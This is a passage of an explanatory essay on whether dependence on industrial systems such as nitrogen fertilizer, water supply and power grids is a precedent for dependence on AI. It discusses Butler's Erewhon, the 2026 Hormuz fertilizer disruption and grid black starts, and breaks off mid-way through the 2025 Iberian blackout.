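# Dependence on industrial systems as a precedent for dependence on AI

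## The argument from existing dependence, and what counts as irreversible

Industrial societies depend on systems that hardly anyone could operate alone or give up. By a common estimate, about half of humanity eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertilizer. Electricity grids power water pumps and the machines that keep hospitals open, and the grids need parts from factories on several continents. People can live on these systems while knowing very little about them. A contributor to Edge, a website of short essays, described an ordinary day at a country cottage (central heating, porridge, the radio news, a trip to the supermarket, paying an electricity bill online) and then began to list what would remain a mystery in it, starting with how the heating oil had reached the house.

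In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people cite dependence on industrial systems as a precedent for opposite purposes. Some find it reassuring because humanity has long relied on things it does not understand and has done well out of it. Others see it as an example of how a society gets into a situation it cannot get out of.

### Two arguments from one fact

The reassuring argument goes roughly like this:

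1. People already depend on industrial systems that few of them could run or rebuild.
2. They have survived this dependence, and it has made them much better off.
3. Dependence on AI would be more of the same.

Conclusion: dependence on AI is not in itself a reason for fear.

The warning argument starts from the same place:

1. People already depend on industrial systems that few of them could run or rebuild.
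2. Nobody chose this dependence.
3. Nobody can now undo it.
4. Dependence on AI could form in the same way, and AI has worse properties than a power station or a fertilizer plant.

Conclusion: people could slide into a dependence on AI that they did not choose, could not leave and would have more cause to regret.

These views are less opposed than they look, since someone could think that the benefits of industrial dependence far outweighed its drawbacks and also that it is irreversible. The main disagreement is over whether AI resembles industry, and in which respects. The reassuring argument is simpler to state but perhaps harder to support, because it requires AI to resemble industry in every respect that made industrial dependence bearable. The warning argument requires dependence on AI to form as industrial dependence did but lead to a different outcome. That position is coherent, but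 anyone who holds it has to explain why the resemblance stops where it does.

People have survived while depending on industrial systems, but the historical record offers little evidence about whether they would survive losing them, because the world has never lost all its power grids or fertilizer plants at once. Long experience with these systems has shown their benefits and provides some evidence of their reliability. Local losses, such as blackouts and wartime shortages, also offer some lessons about what happens when such systems fail. To be reassuring about AI, the argument still needs evidence either that people would survive losing it or that such a loss is very unlikely.

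The claim that nobody chose dependence on industrial systems is too strong. Town councils chose to build waterworks, and governments chose to build national grids. But probably few of them also considered a future in which the wells were gone and the service was the only source. That weaker claim is enough for the warning argument, provided its defenders use it to explain how dependence develops. If a dependence grows out of many separate decisions, each sensible by itself, there may be no moment at which anyone thinks to stop. The absence of a choice doesn't show that a dependence is bad, since nobody chose to depend on language either.

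Critics who say AI has "worse properties" most often mean opacity and agency. Opacity is the degree to which the people who use, run or build a system cannot explain its behaviour. Agency is a system's capacity to choose actions in pursuit of goals, including actions that affect its own use. Some critics add that AI could remove the need for people altogether. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because evidence about fertilizer or power grids cannot support it. Without that evidence, the warning is only that AI may become one more thing people cannot do without, which those who find the industrial precedent reassuring can accept.

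### Butler's naked islanders

Both arguments are more than 150 years old, and Samuel Butler wrote early versions of each. His satirical novel *Erewhon* appeared in March 1872. Its narrator finds a remote country whose people have banned machinery, and translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded them to do it. The treatise's fictional author fears that machines are evolving and will become the masters of humankind. Butler had first tried the idea in an 1863 New Zealand newspaper article and reworked it twice before the novel.

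The passage on dependence is a thought experiment with severe conditions. All machines, which here include knives, levers and clothes, vanish at once, along with all machine-made food. People also lose all knowledge of mechanical laws, so they can make no more machines. They would be left as if naked on a desert island, and the treatise concludes that "we should become extinct in six weeks". A few individuals might survive longer, but within a year or two they would be worse off than monkeys.

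Butler's figure of six weeks is not absurd, since a person takes roughly that long to starve, but he offers no calculation for it. The outcome depends almost entirely on his conditions, especially the loss of knowledge. People who had lost their tools but remembered how to make them would have sharp stones within the hour and could have fire soon after. Many, probably most, would still die, but recovery would have begun. Without that knowledge, it could not begin. Butler's example therefore shows that humans need technology of some kind, but not that they need any particular piece of it.

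The treatise itself uses this gap. It takes the six weeks as proof that nobody can propose destroying all machines, and recommends destroying as many as people can do without. In the novel, the Erewhonians abolish every invention of the previous 271 years, a cut-off they settle on after years of arguing over whether to keep a mangle popular with washerwomen. They are able to give up these machines, but doing so brings a civil war that, by the narrator's account, halves the population.

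In the novel, a second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies. Butler based these pages, too, on an earlier newspaper article. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, holds much the same view today. He writes on his website, The Technium, that tools are extensions of the body, as a honeycomb is an extension of the bee, and that humans have made tools since before they were fully human. Kelly agrees with the treatise about how much humans depend on tools. According to Derek Sivers's notes on Kelly's book *What Technology Wants*, if every last knife and spear disappeared, our species "would not last more than a few months". This doesn't alarm Kelly, because he sees dependence on tools as part of human nature.

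But the fact that people have always needed tools is poor evidence about whether they need a particular modern system. A hunter who lost a spear could make another or set a snare. People worry that some industrial systems, and now AI systems, have no such replacement.

Joy (2000), a computer scientist, gave the warning argument its best-known modern form in a *Wired* essay that quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the American who killed three people with mail bombs. Kaczynski reasoned that as society grows more complex and machines more intelligent, people will let machines make more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running may be too complex for humans to make. By then, he argued, people could not switch the machines off because doing so "would amount to suicide".

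Each step in that argument is conditional, and Kaczynski also allowed that humans might keep control. The last step is the weak one. If people could not make the decisions that keep a very complex system running, that system would fail. But their survival would depend on whether a cruder system, with simpler decisions and lower output, could feed them and keep them warm, and on how fast they could switch to it.

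Some reviewers read Butler's machine chapters as mockery of Darwin. In the preface to the second edition, Butler denied this and described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at another book that no reviewer had guessed. His caution about analogy applies to everyone in this debate, because the industrial precedent is a kind of analogy and each part of it needs checking.

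### Dependence, and dependence that cannot be ended

Dependence here means that losing a system would cause serious harm before a substitute could take its place. Heavy use alone doesn't qualify, since a household that streams films every night would only be annoyed to lose them. A hospital also doesn't depend on the power grid in this sense if its generator starts within seconds of a power cut, because the substitute arrives before serious harm occurs.

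Dependence is irreversible if people cannot end it within a stated time without harm that they would not accept. This definition concerns a planned exit, while the first concerns a sudden loss, so a system can meet one definition but not the other. For example, losing the cottage's oil boiler during a hard frost in January could be dangerous, but replacing it with a heat pump in July would only cost money.

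The boiler also shows why it helps to distinguish a device from its function. The people in the cottage need heat for as long as they live there, but they need the boiler only until they have another source of heat. "We could never give up X" often sounds convincing because X has shifted from meaning the device to meaning the function. With industrial systems, there can be only one device that performs the function on the scale required. Depending on the function is then almost the same as depending on the device, and the question becomes how long it would take to build another. The distinction also affects what counts as recovery. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of the ways AI could lead to catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note that a civilization can recover without reproducing its earlier institutions or technologies.

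"Within a stated time" is there because the word "irreversible" means little without it. Three spans are useful:

- **Over a season**, the length of one winter or one harvest, people have only the stocks, equipment and skills that already exist. Very many dependences are irreversible on this scale, including some quite dull ones. A country that heats its homes with gas cannot stop in November.
- **Over a generation**, some 25 to 30 years, the same country can insulate its houses, replace its boilers and train fitters. Time doesn't automatically help, however. If nobody uses those years to prepare, the old equipment goes for scrap, the people who knew how to work it retire, and leaving becomes harder than it was at the start.
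- **For ever** means that no route back remains, however long people work at it. This is a very demanding claim. Sienicki and Sienicki, who reserve "permanent" for this case, point out that handing decisions to AI does not establish it. People may still hold the right to decide, other systems to turn to, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. To show permanence one has to show that all of these have gone and could not return.

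The warning argument claims that nobody can undo industrial dependence. That is easy to believe if the time allowed is a season, but it is hard to prove that people could never do it. Most of the interesting disagreement is about whether they could do it over a generation.

Writers on AI do slide from one span to another, sometimes within a single paper. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model what happens to human skill as people hand tasks to AI, and conclude that the outcome can be "catastrophic, irreversible dependency". In their model $H$ is human capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $D$ is the share of tasks that people delegate. Capability changes at the rate

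$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H + \varepsilon)(1 - H)(1 - D) - \beta H D$$

The first term is learning, which needs both practice (the $1-D$) and some existing skill to build on (the $H+\varepsilon$), and the second is forgetting. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their respective speeds. The constant $\varepsilon$, set at 0.01 in the model, represents the ability to relearn from almost nothing. Because $\varepsilon$ is above zero, total loss of skill is only "near-absorbing" in the paper's terms. The paper's estimate of the recovery timescale is about $1/(\alpha\varepsilon)$, or $100/\alpha$, which is far longer than institutions plan ahead.

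That figure assumes, in effect, that learning stays as slow as it is at the very beginning. In the equation it speeds up, because every bit of regained skill makes the next bit easier. If people stop delegating entirely ($D = 0$) and start from zero, the time to reach capability $H$ is

$$t = \frac{1}{\alpha(1+\varepsilon)} \ln\frac{H+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon(1-H)}$$

Recovering half of full capability takes about $4.6/\alpha$, less than a twentieth of the stated timescale. Going from half to nine-tenths, which the model treats as ordinary learning, takes another $2.2/\alpha$, so the return from nothing to half takes about twice as long. Depending on $\alpha$, that could be years or lifetimes, but it is finite and not especially unusual. The exit is hard because of the condition $D = 0$, which would require people to take back every task when they were least able to do any of them. How much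 harm that would cause depends on the tasks, and the equation does not model harm.

This is why the definition ends with "harm that they would not accept", which is its least tidy part. What people will accept changes, and populations at war have put up with rationing that would have made them throw out a government in peacetime. The people who decide to end a dependence may also not be the ones who suffer from ending it. It still seems better to make the judgement explicit and state, for each system, what the harm would be and who would bear it. If a dependence counted as irreversible only when ending it was physically impossible, the Erewhonians' dependence on machines would not qualify, nor would almost any other, and the word would not cover what people are afraid of.

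### Five questions

To compare fertilizer, grids, supply chains and AI, one has to put the same questions to each. Piped water makes a simple trial case.

1. **How much harm would its loss cause, and how soon?** For water, a great deal within days. A person lives about three days without drinking, and toilets, fire hydrants and hospitals fail sooner than that.

2. **What could substitute for it?** Bottled water, tankers, wells and rivers, up to a point. Relief agencies commonly work to a minimum of about 15 litres a person a day. For a city of a million that is 15,000 tonnes, or 500 loads of a 30-tonne tanker, every day. A village with a clean spring hardly has a problem. The dependence comes from the size of the city as much as from the pipes, and the pipes are what allowed the city to reach that size.

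3. **Can it be restarted?** Usually, if the pipes are whole and the pumps have power. Engineers refill the mains, flush them and test for contamination, and residents may have to boil their water in the meantime.

4. **Who could rebuild it?** Many people in many places. Civil engineers and plumbers are common, the principles are ancient, and one town's ruined waterworks leaves the next town's engineers free to help. Modern treatment does need chemicals, pumps and electronics from elsewhere, so the answer is worse if the suppliers fail at the same time.

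5. **Who steers it?** A utility, its owners and a regulator, who may do it badly. Residents can find out who these people are, and in many places can vote them or their masters out. The water has no aims of its own.

The first two questions determine whether there is dependence. The questions about restarting and rebuilding help determine how long recovery from a loss would take, and the question about substitutes matters again for a planned exit. By these tests, a large city's dependence on piped water is severe and irreversible over a season. Over a generation, the city could change how it gets water, with more local wells, rainwater tanks or reuse of waste water, but it could never do without a water supply.

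Who controls the system is a somewhat separate question, because neither definition mentions control. People can depend irreversibly on a system that serves them well, as most city-dwellers do with water. Control matters because, if the service begins to harm their interests, people who cannot leave are protected only by the power to change how it is run. With water, the worst case is a negligent or corrupt utility, and there are known ways to replace one.

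## Synthetic nitrogen and the number of people it feeds

Synthetic nitrogen fertilizer is probably the industrial product people are least able to give up. A town that loses its piped water can truck some in from elsewhere, but if the whole world lost its nitrogen fertilizer, there would be no outside supply. The usual evidence for this dependence is an estimate that the fertilizer feeds about half of humanity, and the strength of that evidence depends on where the estimate comes from and how people interpret it. The war that closed the Strait of Hormuz in February 2026 has since tested the dependence, though only through a partial loss of supply.

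### From air and gas to food

Plants need nitrogen to make proteins, and a crop without enough of it stays pale and small. Nitrogen gas makes up 78% of the air, but plants cannot use it because a very strong bond joins the two atoms in each molecule. They can use only "fixed" nitrogen, in which that bond has been broken and the atoms joined to hydrogen or oxygen.

Before the twentieth century, farmers added nitrogen to their fields mainly by spreading manure and growing legumes. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) explains why neither could have substituted for modern fertilizer. Manure recycles nitrogen that plants have already taken up, so its supply is limited. Bacteria on the roots of peas, clover and other legumes fix new nitrogen from the air, but in western Europe in the late nineteenth century legumes typically yielded less than half as much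 as staple cereals, and farmers had little reason to grow more of them.

The German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from air in 1908, and Carl Bosch scaled it up for industry. In a typical plant today the Haber-Bosch process runs like this:

1. Steam reacts with natural gas (methane) to give hydrogen: $\mathrm{CH_4 + 2H_2O \rightarrow CO_2 + 4H_2}$.
2. The hydrogen reacts with nitrogen from air over an iron catalyst, at 400–500 °C and more than a hundred times atmospheric pressure, to give ammonia: $\mathrm{N_2 + 3H_2 \rightarrow 2NH_3}$. Only part of the gas reacts on each pass, so the plant sends the rest round again.
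3. Much of the ammonia then reacts with the carbon dioxide from the first step to make urea, a solid that is 46% nitrogen and travels well in ships and sacks.

Natural gas provides both the hydrogen and the fuel for making synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, as an interviewee from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) told the OPEC Fund (2026). Many Chinese plants use coal instead. Elsewhere, fertilizer plants generally cannot operate without gas.

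Farmers cannot store nitrogen in the ground for a bad year, because rain washes nitrate out of the soil and microbes turn some of it into gas. *Sevenfold variation in global feeding capacity depends on diets, land use* (Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui, 2023) estimates that crops take up only about 44% of the nitrogen that reaches the world's cropland. A field that gets no fertilizer has only the nitrogen supplied by rain, legumes and decaying organic matter, and its yield drops in the same season. The organic matter keeps that first harvest well above zero, but later harvests get worse as it runs down. Phosphorus, another of the three main nutrients, can build up in soil. Fields that have had plenty of it for decades hold a reserve, so many farmers can skip applying it for a year.

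### Where "half of humanity" comes from

The most widely used version of the number is a data series, Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026). Its compilers read the shares off a graph in a 2008 paper by Erisman and colleagues, *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*: nothing in 1900, 44% of the world's population in 2000 and 48% in 2008. They drew straight lines between those years, and for every year after 2008 they kept the share at 48%. Then they multiplied by population. For 2023, the last year in the series, the sum is

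$$0.48 \times 8.09 \text{ billion} \approx 3.9 \text{ billion people}$$

The compilers hold the share of people fed by synthetic nitrogen flat after 2008, so the number fed has grown since then only because the population has. To support the flat share, they cite Rosa and Gabrielli (2023), who estimated that synthetic nitrogen fed about 3.8 billion people in 2019. They also cite Vaclav Smil, a historian of energy and food, who in 2002 put the share at about 40% around 2000.

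| Estimate | Year it describes | Share of humanity | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smil | about 2000 | about 40% | 2.5 billion |
| Erisman and colleagues | 2000 | 44% | 2.7 billion |
| Erisman and colleagues | 2008 | 48% | 3.3 billion |
| Rosa and Gabrielli | 2019 | about 49% | 3.8 billion |
| Our World in Data | 2023 | 48%, by assumption | 3.9 billion |

These estimates agree well enough that "40 to 50%" is a fair summary, and more precision isn't worth arguing over. The figure of 3.9 billion is the difference between the population that farming supports now and the smaller one it would support without synthetic nitrogen, if diets, land and everything else stayed the same. It doesn't refer to an identifiable group of people.

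One weakness of that comparison is that nitrogen did not raise yields by itself. Plant breeding, irrigation and machinery also contributed, as Our World in Data concedes, and their contributions don't simply add up. Much of the benefit of modern short-stemmed wheat comes from its ability to carry a heavily fertilized ear without falling over. Breeding and nitrogen produced the extra grain jointly, so any division of credit between them is partly a convention.

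The other weakness is the assumption that diets stay as they are. Rich countries give much of their harvest to animals and biofuel plants, so they could lose a lot of nitrogen before anyone there had to go hungry. Poorer countries have less to spare. The share of people who need synthetic nitrogen for basic nutrition may be below 48% in rich countries and above it in poorer ones. So the figure isn't a forecast of deaths, and using it as one, as people do in both arguments about AI, ignores everything people could change.

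### What farmland could support without it

Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui's model, ALPHA, follows nitrogen through the world's cropland, pasture and livestock, and uses the nitrogen in food as a measure of its protein. They fitted it to data for 1961–2013, then raised its inputs to the highest levels they found plausible while keeping the total farmed area fixed. In the model, present farmland could feed about 8–20 billion people with unlimited synthetic fertilizer and about 3–14 billion with organic methods only.

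Those are enormous ranges, and the core of the model shows why. Let $C$ be the nitrogen in harvested crops, $G$ that in grazed grass and $R$ that in straw and other residues used as feed. If people give a fraction $a$ of the crops to animals, and animals convert feed into meat, milk and eggs with efficiency $e$, the edible harvest is

$$F = (1-a)\,C + e\,(aC + G + R)$$

About 72% of $F$ ends up as food supply, after seed, losses and other uses. Dividing by 4.43 kg of nitrogen per person per year, the average in 2013, gives the number of people. (That is roughly 76 grams of protein a day, so it is a comfortable ration.)

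The efficiency $e$ was 8.7% in 2013, and the scenarios raise it to 11.2%. At the higher efficiency, feeding animals 100 kg of crop nitrogen that people could have eaten returns about 11 kg of nitrogen in animal products. Diet accounts for most of the range in how many people can be fed with synthetic fertilizer. At the top of the range, 20 billion people, animals eat only grass and residues, and animal products supply 15% of people's protein, compared with 35% today, excluding seafood. At the bottom, 70% of crops go to animals.

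Land use matters less, within the limits the model allows. Turning 100 million hectares of pasture into cropland raises output if farmers have unlimited fertilizer, but makes little difference with organic methods because there isn't enough nitrogen for the new fields.

For organic farming the decisive variable is waste. When nitrogen is scarce, every kilogram that washes into a river is in effect a kilogram of lost harvest. The model has two organic scenarios. In one, crops go on taking up 44% of the nitrogen they receive and farmers return 35% of the recoverable manure nitrogen to cropland, as now. In the other those figures rise to 70% and 80%. Each scenario also has a version with much more natural fixation and recycling. With animal protein at roughly today's share, the results are:

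| Organic farming with... | Today's fixation and recycling | Expanded fixation and recycling |
|---|---|---|
| today's nitrogen efficiency | about 5 billion people | about 7.4 billion |
| high nitrogen efficiency | about 7.5 billion | just over 10.4 billion |

The world has about 8.3 billion people, and the version of the UN's medium projection used in the paper peaks at 10.4 billion. Only the figure in the table's bottom right-hand cell would be enough without a change of diet. A fully vegan diet would not make the other figures sufficient. In the high-efficiency scenario, it would cut the number of people who could be fed from a maximum of 13.9 billion to 6.6 billion, because cropland would lose the nitrogen that grazing animals bring from pasture in their manure.

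Reaching that cell would take a vast effort. "Expanded fixation" means sowing all the world's fallow land, some 100 million hectares, with fodder legumes, putting half of all cropland into eight-year rotations with two years of legumes, and growing four times as much green manure. "Expanded recycling" means returning 30% of the nitrogen in the food supply to farms through treated sewage and food waste, up from 5%. The first would add about 33 million tonnes of nitrogen a year and the second perhaps 9 million. Farmers now apply somewhat over 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen a year, so the rest would have to come from wasting less.

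Real farms would probably not do so well, and no large country has farmed entirely the way the model requires. The results are upper bounds that assume food goes wherever it is needed and that water, pests and phosphorus never limit harvests. Only a few countries, including Denmark, France and the United States, have reached 70% efficiency on cropland while keeping yields high, and they did it with synthetic fertilizer, which farmers can apply when the crop needs it. Certified organic farms cover about 1.5% of farmland, and many of them use manure from conventional farms, so some of their nitrogen also came from Haber-Bosch plants.

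Still, the paper is evidence that billions of people do not have to depend on synthetic nitrogen forever. It suggests that a world without synthetic nitrogen is physically possible but would be very hard to achieve.

### A sudden loss and a planned exit

The top left-hand cell most closely represents a sudden loss of synthetic nitrogen, after soils have run down but before anyone has adapted. In that case, about 3.3 billion people would be without food on present diets. Multiplying today's population by 48% gives 4.0 billion. The rough agreement between two different methods makes the estimate more credible.

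The physical shortage in the first year would be smaller than either figure suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that the first unfertilized cereal harvest fell by 40%, to 1,800 million tonnes. Shared equally among 8.3 billion people, that is about 217 kg each, or some 2,000 kilocalories a day before losses and seed. People could survive on this if they stopped feeding grain to animals and if countries shared the harvest. Neither would happen by itself. Rich buyers would outbid poor ones, as they do in ordinary food crises, and by the second year the soil would contain less nitrogen and farmers would have slaughtered much of the livestock. A sudden and complete loss of synthetic nitrogen would therefore do grave harm within about a year, and people in some places would go hungry long before that.

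Sri Lanka is a small example of a country trying to give up synthetic fertilizer within a season. The government banned imports of it in the spring of 2021. Farmers protested and rice production fell, though the country could still buy rice abroad. The government lifted most of the ban that November.

By the definition used here, dependence on synthetic nitrogen is clearly irreversible over a season. Over a generation, whether it can be reversed depends on what people are trying to give up. Crops will always need fixed nitrogen. Giving up the Haber-Bosch process would take all the measures described above (legumes, sewage and careful manuring), and probably eating less meat. Giving up natural gas would be much easier, because electricity can split water to make the hydrogen and the rest of the ammonia plant can stay much the same. At about 10 megawatt-hours per tonne, making the world's roughly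 180 million tonnes of ammonia this way would take around 6% of the electricity the world generates. This would be expensive but realistic, and it would tie food production more closely to the power grid.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and shipping nearly stopped through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. According to the Food Security Portal, a service run by IFPRI, the closure put about a third of the world's seaborne fertilizer trade at risk and blocked the export route for about 21 million tonnes of urea a year. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026) cites S&P Global's estimates that the disruption affected 29% of world trade in urea and nearly half of the trade in sulfur.

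These are shares of trade, and most urea is never shipped by sea. The world produces about 200 million tonnes a year, so the blocked capacity was roughly a tenth of output. The loss of production was smaller still, at 5.5 million tonnes according to an estimate made during the conflict and reported by the International Fertilizer Association. The episode is therefore limited evidence about losing synthetic nitrogen, because the world lost only a few per cent.

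Even so, prices jumped. Urea had cost around $400 a tonne before the war. Argus (2026), a price-reporting agency, recorded nearly $780 at Gulf ports by mid-April, and the Fertiliser Association of India cites a peak of $947 in May, according to Mukherjee (2026), in *Urea price fall may limit fertiliser subsidy hit in FY27*. Then they fell almost as fast. By September IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026) described nitrogen markets as returning to pre-war levels, although the strait was still shut to most traffic. The lowest offers in India's autumn import tender were about $352, as IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #34* (2026) reported. (IFDC is a development organization that specializes in fertilizer.)

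Part of the recovery came from other exporters replacing lost supply. Worldwide nitrogen exports from January to June were only about 9% lower than a year earlier, even though Saudi Arabia's fell by 63% and Qatar's by 37%, because China, the United States and others sold more. These are IFPRI figures, reported in *La crise mondiale des engrais s’aggrave avec les perturbations du trafic* (2026) by ABNA, a partisan outlet. The half-year includes two months of peace, so the wartime drop was steeper. In the autumn China approved two more rounds of urea exports, each of perhaps 1.5–2 million tonnes.

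Prices also fell because farmers bought less. UkrAgroConsult's *Global nitrogen fertilizer prices fall 1.5 times amid weak demand* cites data from the brokerage StoneX suggesting a cut of around 5% in worldwide nitrogen use. When prices fall for this reason, part of the shortage shifts to the next harvest, where it will be harder to see, so the lower price is not a sign that fertilizer is plentiful.

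The gas shortage also reduced fertilizer production well beyond the Gulf. Bangladesh shut four of its five fertilizer factories, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group, and three urea plants in India cut output. Both countries had the factories and the people to run them but not enough gas. Rosa and Gabrielli estimate that about 1.8 billion people worldwide eat food that depends on imported fertilizer or on fertilizer made from imported gas. That is nearly half of the people synthetic nitrogen feeds. Domestic factories can hide a country's dependence on imported gas until the imports stop.

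In Europe, the problems were still getting worse in November. High gas prices and weak demand had stopped or slowed plants in Germany, France and Spain, according to Világgazdaság's *Brüsszel felébredt, és már látja* (2026), and traders estimated that nitrogen purchases were 15–20% below the seasonal norm. One of the two ammonia units at Piesteritz in Germany had been idle since August.

### Sulfur, and the harvests of 2027

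Phosphate is the fertilizer that has stayed in short supply. Manufacturers treat phosphate rock with sulfuric acid to make a fertilizer that plants can absorb, and most of the sulfur for the acid is a byproduct of cleaning oil and gas. Refiners don't process more crude when fertilizer companies run short of sulfur. The Middle East supplied about half of the world's sulfur exports. By August, sulfur prices had more than doubled since the end of February, and S&P Global's *Sulfur scramble* (2026) reported that phosphate producers in the Americas were cutting output. Metal producers, who also need sulfur, could pay more. IFDC (2026) found in the same month that some phosphate plants had shut down entirely. Phosphate prices came under downward pressure in October because buyers were resisting them, but the production cuts remained.

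Few people who worried about fertilizer before 2026 seem to have worried much about sulfur. Urea, sulfur and the gas for other countries' factories all passed through one stretch of water, and their supply suffered what engineers call a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail together because they share the same weak part. The longest shortage was of phosphorus, which was somewhat lucky because soils can store it, but many African soils have little in reserve.

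The overall effect on food has so far been modest. In April the chief economist of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) warned of a dangerous rise in food prices later in the year. On 4 December FAO (2026) forecast a 2026 cereal harvest of 3,000 million tonnes, only 1.7% below the year before, and its index of food commodity prices was 5.4% higher than in November 2025. World cereal stocks are expected to grow, but FAO (2026) attributes much of the growth to grain piling up in Russia and Ukraine for lack of export routes, so it offers importers little reassurance.

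This is weak evidence that the world can do without Gulf fertilizer, because many northern farmers had bought their nitrogen before the war began. The 2027 harvests will be a better test. In its December forecast, FAO says that high fertilizer and fuel costs are discouraging wheat planting among major producers outside South Asia, and that maize planting in South Africa may fall by about 10%. A strong El Niño, the Pacific warming that disturbs rainfall across the tropics, is also under way, so if harvests are bad it will be hard to tell how much of the loss is due to fertilizer.

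Averages also don't show where harm comes first. Jorge Moreira da Silva, who leads the UN's effort to get fertilizer through the strait, said in November that 45 million people could face severe food insecurity if farmers keep missing planting seasons. Villalobos and Pollard's *UN official urges Iran, US to let fertilisers through Hormuz Strait* also reports his statement that fertilizer prices had risen by 30% since the blockades. That increase is hard to reconcile with urea at $352, unless it reflects phosphate and the cost of delivery. But farmers in Nepal don't pay the Indian tender price, and Nepali officials said that farmers there could no longer afford fertilizer at all.

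### Who can restart it, and who steers it

Restarting a stopped ammonia plant is expensive and can take weeks even when gas is available. Világgazdaság warns that plants idled for lack of demand this autumn may not be ready when farmers want fertilizer in the spring. Building a new plant takes several years, but companies in dozens of countries run ammonia plants, so if those in one region fail, other regions can help. The Gulf's customers got through 2026 largely for that reason. A loss on the scale of the "half of humanity" argument would require plants everywhere to stop at once, most plausibly because the power or gas they all need had failed, and the regions that might otherwise help would then be short of fertilizer too.

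No single body controls the fertilizer supply in the way that one can control a town's water. In 2026 Iran blockaded the strait and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. BSS's *Global fertiliser trade down 30% this year amid Mideast war* (2026) reported in June that China, Russia, Turkey and Egypt had limited their exports to protect their own farmers. IFPRI's modelling for the Food Security Portal shows how such limits protect users at home but worsen the shortage for everyone else. Subsidies have a similar effect through prices. India kept urea at 242 rupees for a 45 kg bag throughout the crisis, and its fertilizer association expects a subsidy bill of about 2.5 trillion rupees, some 47% over budget. Indian farmers can judge that spending when they vote, but Nepal's farmers have no vote in India or China and no say over the strait.

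## Electricity grids that need power to restart

Fertilizer plants, water pumps and the factories that make their spare parts all run on electricity, so a long, widespread blackout would stop many of the things people would need to end it. Most power stations also need outside electricity to start. In a black start, engineers restart a grid after a total shutdown without outside power. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal showed that people can restore a grid within a day under good conditions. It is much less clear what would happen if the equipment were broken and neighbouring grids were also down.

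### Why power stations need power

A coal station has to crush coal, blow air into the furnace and pump water through the boiler before it can generate anything. A gas turbine needs a motor to spin it up and a supply of high-pressure gas. Every large station also has oil pumps, valves, sensors and safety systems that need electricity, which normally comes from the grid. Nuclear stations are the hardest to restart after a blackout. They usually take several days, according to *Hydropower Plants as Black Start Resources* (Gracia, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019), and American safety rules forbid restarting one while the grid is still unstable.

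Hydroelectric stations are the best suited to restarting a grid, because the water stored behind the dam needs no preparation. A small diesel generator can open the gates, and the falling water then drives the turbines. About 40% of the units that the United States keeps ready for black starts are hydroelectric, though hydroelectric units are only about 10% of its generating capacity. Wind and solar farms can in principle start a grid if they have suitable electronics, but planners can't count on wind or sun at the time.

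### A black start, step by step

The details vary, but the procedure generally goes like this:

1. Operators open switches across the dead network to divide it into separate islands. In each island a diesel generator or a battery starts one self-starting unit.
2. That unit energizes a line to a larger power station nearby. This is delicate because a long line carrying almost no current pushes the voltage up.
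3. The larger station uses the power to start its own pumps and fans. Electric motors draw about ten times their normal power for a moment as they start, so the first unit has to be big enough to take the jolt.
4. Operators connect customers in blocks. They need some customers early on, because generators run more steadily with something to supply. If a block is too large the generators slow down, and automatic protection disconnects them. Blocks also draw more than usual after a long outage, since all the fridges and heaters come on together.
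5. Once two islands are steady, operators join them. The voltage, the frequency and the timing of the alternating current must match on both sides before anyone closes the switch. If they don't, the surge can shut down both islands or damage the generators.
6. The joined islands start more stations and connect more customers until the whole grid is running.

A mistake at any of the later steps can black out an island and force its operators to start again. The Texas grid has only weak links to its neighbours, and the *Black Start Procedure* (2025) from ERCOT, the company that operates it, gives a range of multiple days to weeks for full restoration. ERCOT has never had to carry out a full restoration.

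### The loop between gas and electricity

Texas came close to needing a black start in February 2021, when a winter storm froze both power stations and gas wells. FERC, the federal energy regulator, has acknowledged that the storm also disabled some of the black start units. FERC and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, then studied whether the Texas grid could restart in extreme cold.

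FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) describes how the gas and electricity industries depend on each other. Gas-fired power stations need pressurized gas, while gas processing plants and many pipeline compressors need electricity. After a total blackout, the gas system could run down before the grid had recovered enough to power it. All 28 black start units in Texas used gas as their main fuel, according to a Reuters report cited in OK Energy Today's *FERC and others say Texas relies too much on natural gas* (2023).

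Oil stored on site can break this loop, because some of the units can burn it as well as gas. The study recommended testing whether these units can start entirely on oil, storing gas away from the wells, and writing a joint plan to reconnect vital gas facilities first. ERCOT now runs a group that brings pipeline companies into its planning. A few days of stored oil would be ample for a restart like Spain's, but might not be enough for one that took weeks.

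### Ninety seconds in April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, about 55 million people in Spain and Portugal lost their electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 specialists to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the event as the first European blackout caused by voltage that was too high.

The explanation depends on reactive power, which is energy that sloshes back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing any useful work. Coils, such as those in motors, absorb it and pull the voltage down. Capacitors supply it and push the voltage up. A transmission line does both. As Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains, the amount a line supplies depends on the square of its voltage $V$, and the amount it absorbs on the square of its current $I$. With constants $a$ and $b$ for a given line, the net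 supply is

$$Q = aV^2 - bI^2$$

If the current halves, the reactive power a line absorbs falls to a quarter, so lightly loaded lines raise the voltage around them. Reactive power also travels poorly over long distances, so operators have to correct a voltage problem close to where it occurs.

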